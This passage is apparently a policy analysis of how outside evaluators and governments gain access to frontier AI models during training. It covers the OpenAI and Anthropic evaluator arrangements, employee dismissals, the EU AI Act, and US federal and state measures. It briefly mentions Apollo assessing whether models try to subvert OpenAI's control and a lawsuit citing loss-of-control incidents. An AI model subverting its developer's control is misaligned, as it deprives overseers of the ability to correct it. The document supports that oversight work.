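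Anthropic has also engaged Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and is paying it directly. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic has acknowledged that how to fund independent evaluation is unsettled, and it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

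METR may be limited more by staff than by money. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026), although it announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. The six people at Anthropic are more than a tenth of its staff, and METR has since taken on work at OpenAI.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its program on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The company's wording is more explicit about training than anything the two government institutes have published. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors may receive model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, and records from monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. Access will vary considerably between assessors.

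Apollo has the broadest access to training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models try to subvert the company's control over them. The team will examine whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can elicit it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. The team will have code, datasets and the results of reinforcement learning runs, including the rewards, and will be able to query intermediate checkpoints. With both checkpoints and reward records, Apollo could investigate when and why a behavior appeared.

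The access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold material because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavorable.

METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's promise to give METR samples of the relevant checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks during training and evaluation, and monitoring records. OpenAI doesn't say whether the run is still under way. If it has ended, METR can trace how the model's behavior developed but can't influence the run.

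OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment's scope was narrower than METR's own proposal for assessing alignment. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) dates that proposal to October. Under the proposal, evaluators of unreleased models would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions.

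Transluce, another nonprofit, will assess the quality of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs during post-training. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of the six-week pilot, which was due to start in early December. Transluce staff will get privileged access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and will read transcripts from previous training and evaluation runs. Transluce says this isn't comparable to employee-level access. The two organizations intend to follow up with broader access in early 2027, but haven't settled the details.

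Goodfire seems likely to get closest to a live training run. It specializes in interpretability, the study of the calculations inside a model, and will work with OpenAI's researchers to monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behavior and improve alignment. But it also has the weakest claim to be an outside check on OpenAI. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own staff, and thezvi thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns, though Mother Jones found its terms the vaguest of the four.

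#### If OpenAI refuses

Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go directly to the committee. No regulator or court is involved. But refusals do more damage to OpenAI's reputation when they are published, and no published agreement with either government institute provides for publishing them.

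Publication rules are tighter for models the public hasn't seen. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. Its complete findings go to the board committee, so the US and UK institutes would learn nothing about an unreleased model from the public report. Apollo can publish its conclusions, but OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential evidence. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect what readers can check.

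#### The gap between the pledge and the terms

Many safety researchers regarded the terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said the assessors' scopes were very narrow in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio. She said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none had access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

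thezvi made what may be the more important objection for safety policy, which is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Even so, he welcomed the assessments as a first step, since no one had forced OpenAI to do anything.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said assessors could ask to talk to employees who weren't on the list. The limits aren't entirely surprising. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessors on 22 September, ten days after Altman's pledge, and that one of them was time to fix findings before publication.

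The terms are still a considerable advance in access during training. In June, METR received the final checkpoint of a model that was about to launch. By November, OpenAI had agreed to give two outside groups checkpoints from different points in training, along with some of the records needed to interpret them. It is less certain whether the groups can use this material well in pilots of a few months. METR based its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack on six days on site, and had so much material that it had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment and reliability it considered significantly worse than those of human researchers.

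### The dismissals at OpenAI

The dispute over employees' contact with evaluators began before the company announced its terms. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what a spokesperson called "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said publicly that they believed they were fired for how they communicated with third-party evaluators, CNBC reported. All three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, according to thezvi.

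Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. He also said that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access, although Altman had already publicly promised employee-like access. OpenAI disputed the claim that the dismissals were for contact with evaluators. It said it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalizing contracts with them.

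Both accounts could be true, since an employee who gives an evaluator unapproved material may well break a confidentiality policy and may also be dismissed for communicating with the evaluator. Neither side has published the messages involved, so outsiders can't judge whether the material was commercially sensitive or mainly embarrassing.

The dismissals' effect on staff may matter more than the reasons for them. Assessors who see a model's training still rely on employees to tell them which run to examine, which alerts the company discounted, and which checkpoint looked odd. OpenAI's terms add further caution, because Apollo can't publish what it learns in a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its staff to share information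 with METR as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks.

### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

Of the laws compared here, only the European Union's AI Act lets a public body demand access to a model. Its rules on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

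Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, to evaluate a model if the developer's documents aren't enough to show whether the developer complies with the Act. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, which are dangers serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Commission can request access through an application programming interface (API), which lets software query the model, or through other technical means, including source code. It can also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

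This power is far stronger than anything in the voluntary agreements, but it probably doesn't extend to an unreleased model in training. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market", and Article 2 excludes research, testing and development activity before that point. A developer could therefore refuse a request for a checkpoint from its next model by arguing that the Act doesn't yet apply to that model.

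Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to assess systemic risks that may stem from the models' development as well as their use. The Commission could argue that it can't check compliance without information from training. That seems a good basis for demanding documents about the development of a model already on sale, but a weaker one for demanding a checkpoint of a model not yet on sale.

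The power may reach further when a company keeps training a model after releasing it. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission treated a developer's work on a model after the main pretraining run as part of the same model's life cycle. On that view, the AI Office could ask for a newer snapshot of a model already on the market, perhaps while the developer was still training it. Its power to do so would depend on whether the Commission regarded the snapshot as the same model, and the developer would have good reason to contest that.

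#### Notice of a training run

The Commission can also learn of a training run through the Act's notification rule. As adopted, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold or of learning that it will. According to the Act's explanatory recitals, developers allocate computing power in advance and so can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold.

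If a developer uses 10²⁶ operations at a steady rate over 100 days of pretraining, the run passes the threshold on day 10. The developer must then notify the Commission by day 24, with 76 days of pretraining left. If the developer knew from its plans that the run would pass the threshold, the two weeks would start earlier. Notification could give the Commission the knowledge that the US and UK institutes lack, but it wouldn't by itself entitle the Commission to a checkpoint.

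#### The safety chapter of the code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, gives developers a recognized way to show compliance with the EU AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories agree to run lighter tests throughout a model's life cycle, including training, at trigger points they define in advance, such as a level of training compute or a stage of development. They also agree to carry out a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market.

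The developer runs the tests during training. The AI Office receives the developer's safety framework and, by release, a report on the model. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for developers that can't find qualified evaluators. Their testing is part of the full assessment before release, so a developer could arrange all of it after training had ended.

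The code is similar to the Seoul commitments, under which companies assess their own models during training where appropriate, but it is backed by a legal penalty. A company can decline to sign the code, as Meta did, but must still comply with the Act and show the Commission how it does so.

### The revoked US duty to report training runs

The United States once required companies developing the largest models to report to the federal government on training they were planning or carrying out. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, set this requirement for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to describe how they protected the training process from theft and attack, who held the model's weights, and how the model performed in safety tests.

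The order required developers to tell the government about models in training but didn't entitle the government to access them. Because the duty covered planned training, officials could have known about a run before it began. The US AI Safety Institute could then have asked for a checkpoint, and a developer unwilling to share one would have had to refuse openly instead of not mentioning the run.

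The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president collect information from industry. Willfully breaking that law can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine would hardly have mattered to a frontier developer, though the threat of prosecution might have. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but never finalized it. Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, and AGORA, a database of AI laws, now lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. Executive Order 14409 lets developers ask the government about a model under development but doesn't require them to report one.

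### Audit laws in the states

States have since moved toward requiring or licensing outside auditors. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two bills on independent verification organizations, outside groups that check whether AI companies meet safety criteria. One bill creates a framework for these groups, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic had supported both bills since August, and OpenAI endorsed them the day Newsom signed them. CNBC reported that Connecticut and Virginia had also taken steps toward using these organizations. An Illinois bill, SB 315, also addresses audits.

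The idea comes largely from Fathom, a policy nonprofit that proposed a scheme in June 2025 in which the government would license evaluators to test the companies. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that without government oversight, evaluators that depend on a few large developers for revenue may "start rubber-stamping stuff". Licensing could reduce that risk, because an evaluator that approved everything might lose its license.

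Licensing an auditor does not in itself entitle the auditor or the state to a checkpoint. An auditor normally checks whether a company follows its own rules or the law, and can often do so from records. An audit could still reveal a good deal about training if the rules cover it, for example if the company has promised to test the model at set points.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, applies to some models before release. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a frontier model. The largest developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Like the 2023 federal order, the law gives the government information rather than access to a model.

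Lawsuits could produce information about training too. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, citing 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control, ITPro reported. If the case goes ahead, the state could seek records of training runs through the court. But it would see them only after the runs had ended, probably long after.

### Bills in Congress

Several federal bills would require outside testing, and most of them tie it to deployment. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Gottheimer and Lawler bill would require reviews before a model's first release.

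Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The bill would bring independent verification organizations into federal law. Fathom helped draft it, and Chris Lehane of OpenAI told one of its sponsors that he supported the verification provision. As with California's laws, the licensed organizations would get the direct access.

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would go further, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to give the department the materials it needed on request, which could include code, training data and model weights. Companies that broke the rules would face penalties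 of at least $1 million a day.

The bill bars developers from deploying a model without taking part in the program, but its requirement to hand over materials isn't limited to models ready for release. The department could therefore argue that it was entitled to weights from a training run still under way. A developer might reply that Congress intended the program to test finished systems. Neither argument matters unless the bill passes, and it will lapse if it is still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

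### Which routes give a public body a checkpoint

None of the routes now in force clearly gives a public body a right to a checkpoint before training ends. The EU's power to evaluate models comes closest, but it probably allows this only when a developer is still training a model that is already on the market. The embedded evaluators have the best access in practice, but they are private organizations with no legal right to it.

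| Route | Does the text name training? | Who gets access? | To what? | What happens on refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Yes, as a stage that companies monitor | An auditor the company chooses | Evidence that the company's controls work | No legal penalty |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Yes | Four private organizations | Selected checkpoints, training records or internal tests, depending on the assessor | OpenAI decides; Apollo and Transluce can publish how limits affected their work |
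| METR at Anthropic | Not in the reported terms, but Anthropic said evaluators could observe training | METR | Internal systems, except customer data, privileged information and model architecture | No legal penalty; METR will report the limits of its access |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | No; the Act excludes development before a model reaches the market | The Commission and experts it appoints | General-purpose models, including source code | A fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
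| EU code of practice | Yes, through tests at set trigger points | The developer, and outside evaluators before release | The model; the AI Office gets reports | Signing is voluntary, but the Act still applies |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, in defining which developers it covers | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Summaries of risks from internal use | Civil penalties |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Not in the provisions CNBC described | Licensed private organizations | Evidence that companies meet safety criteria | Not in force |
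| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (proposed) | Not as a set time for testing | Department of Energy | Code, training data and weights on request | At least $1 million a day, if passed |
| 2023 US reporting duty (revoked) | Yes, including planned runs | Federal government | Reports, without the model | Fine or prison under the Defense Production Act, while in force |
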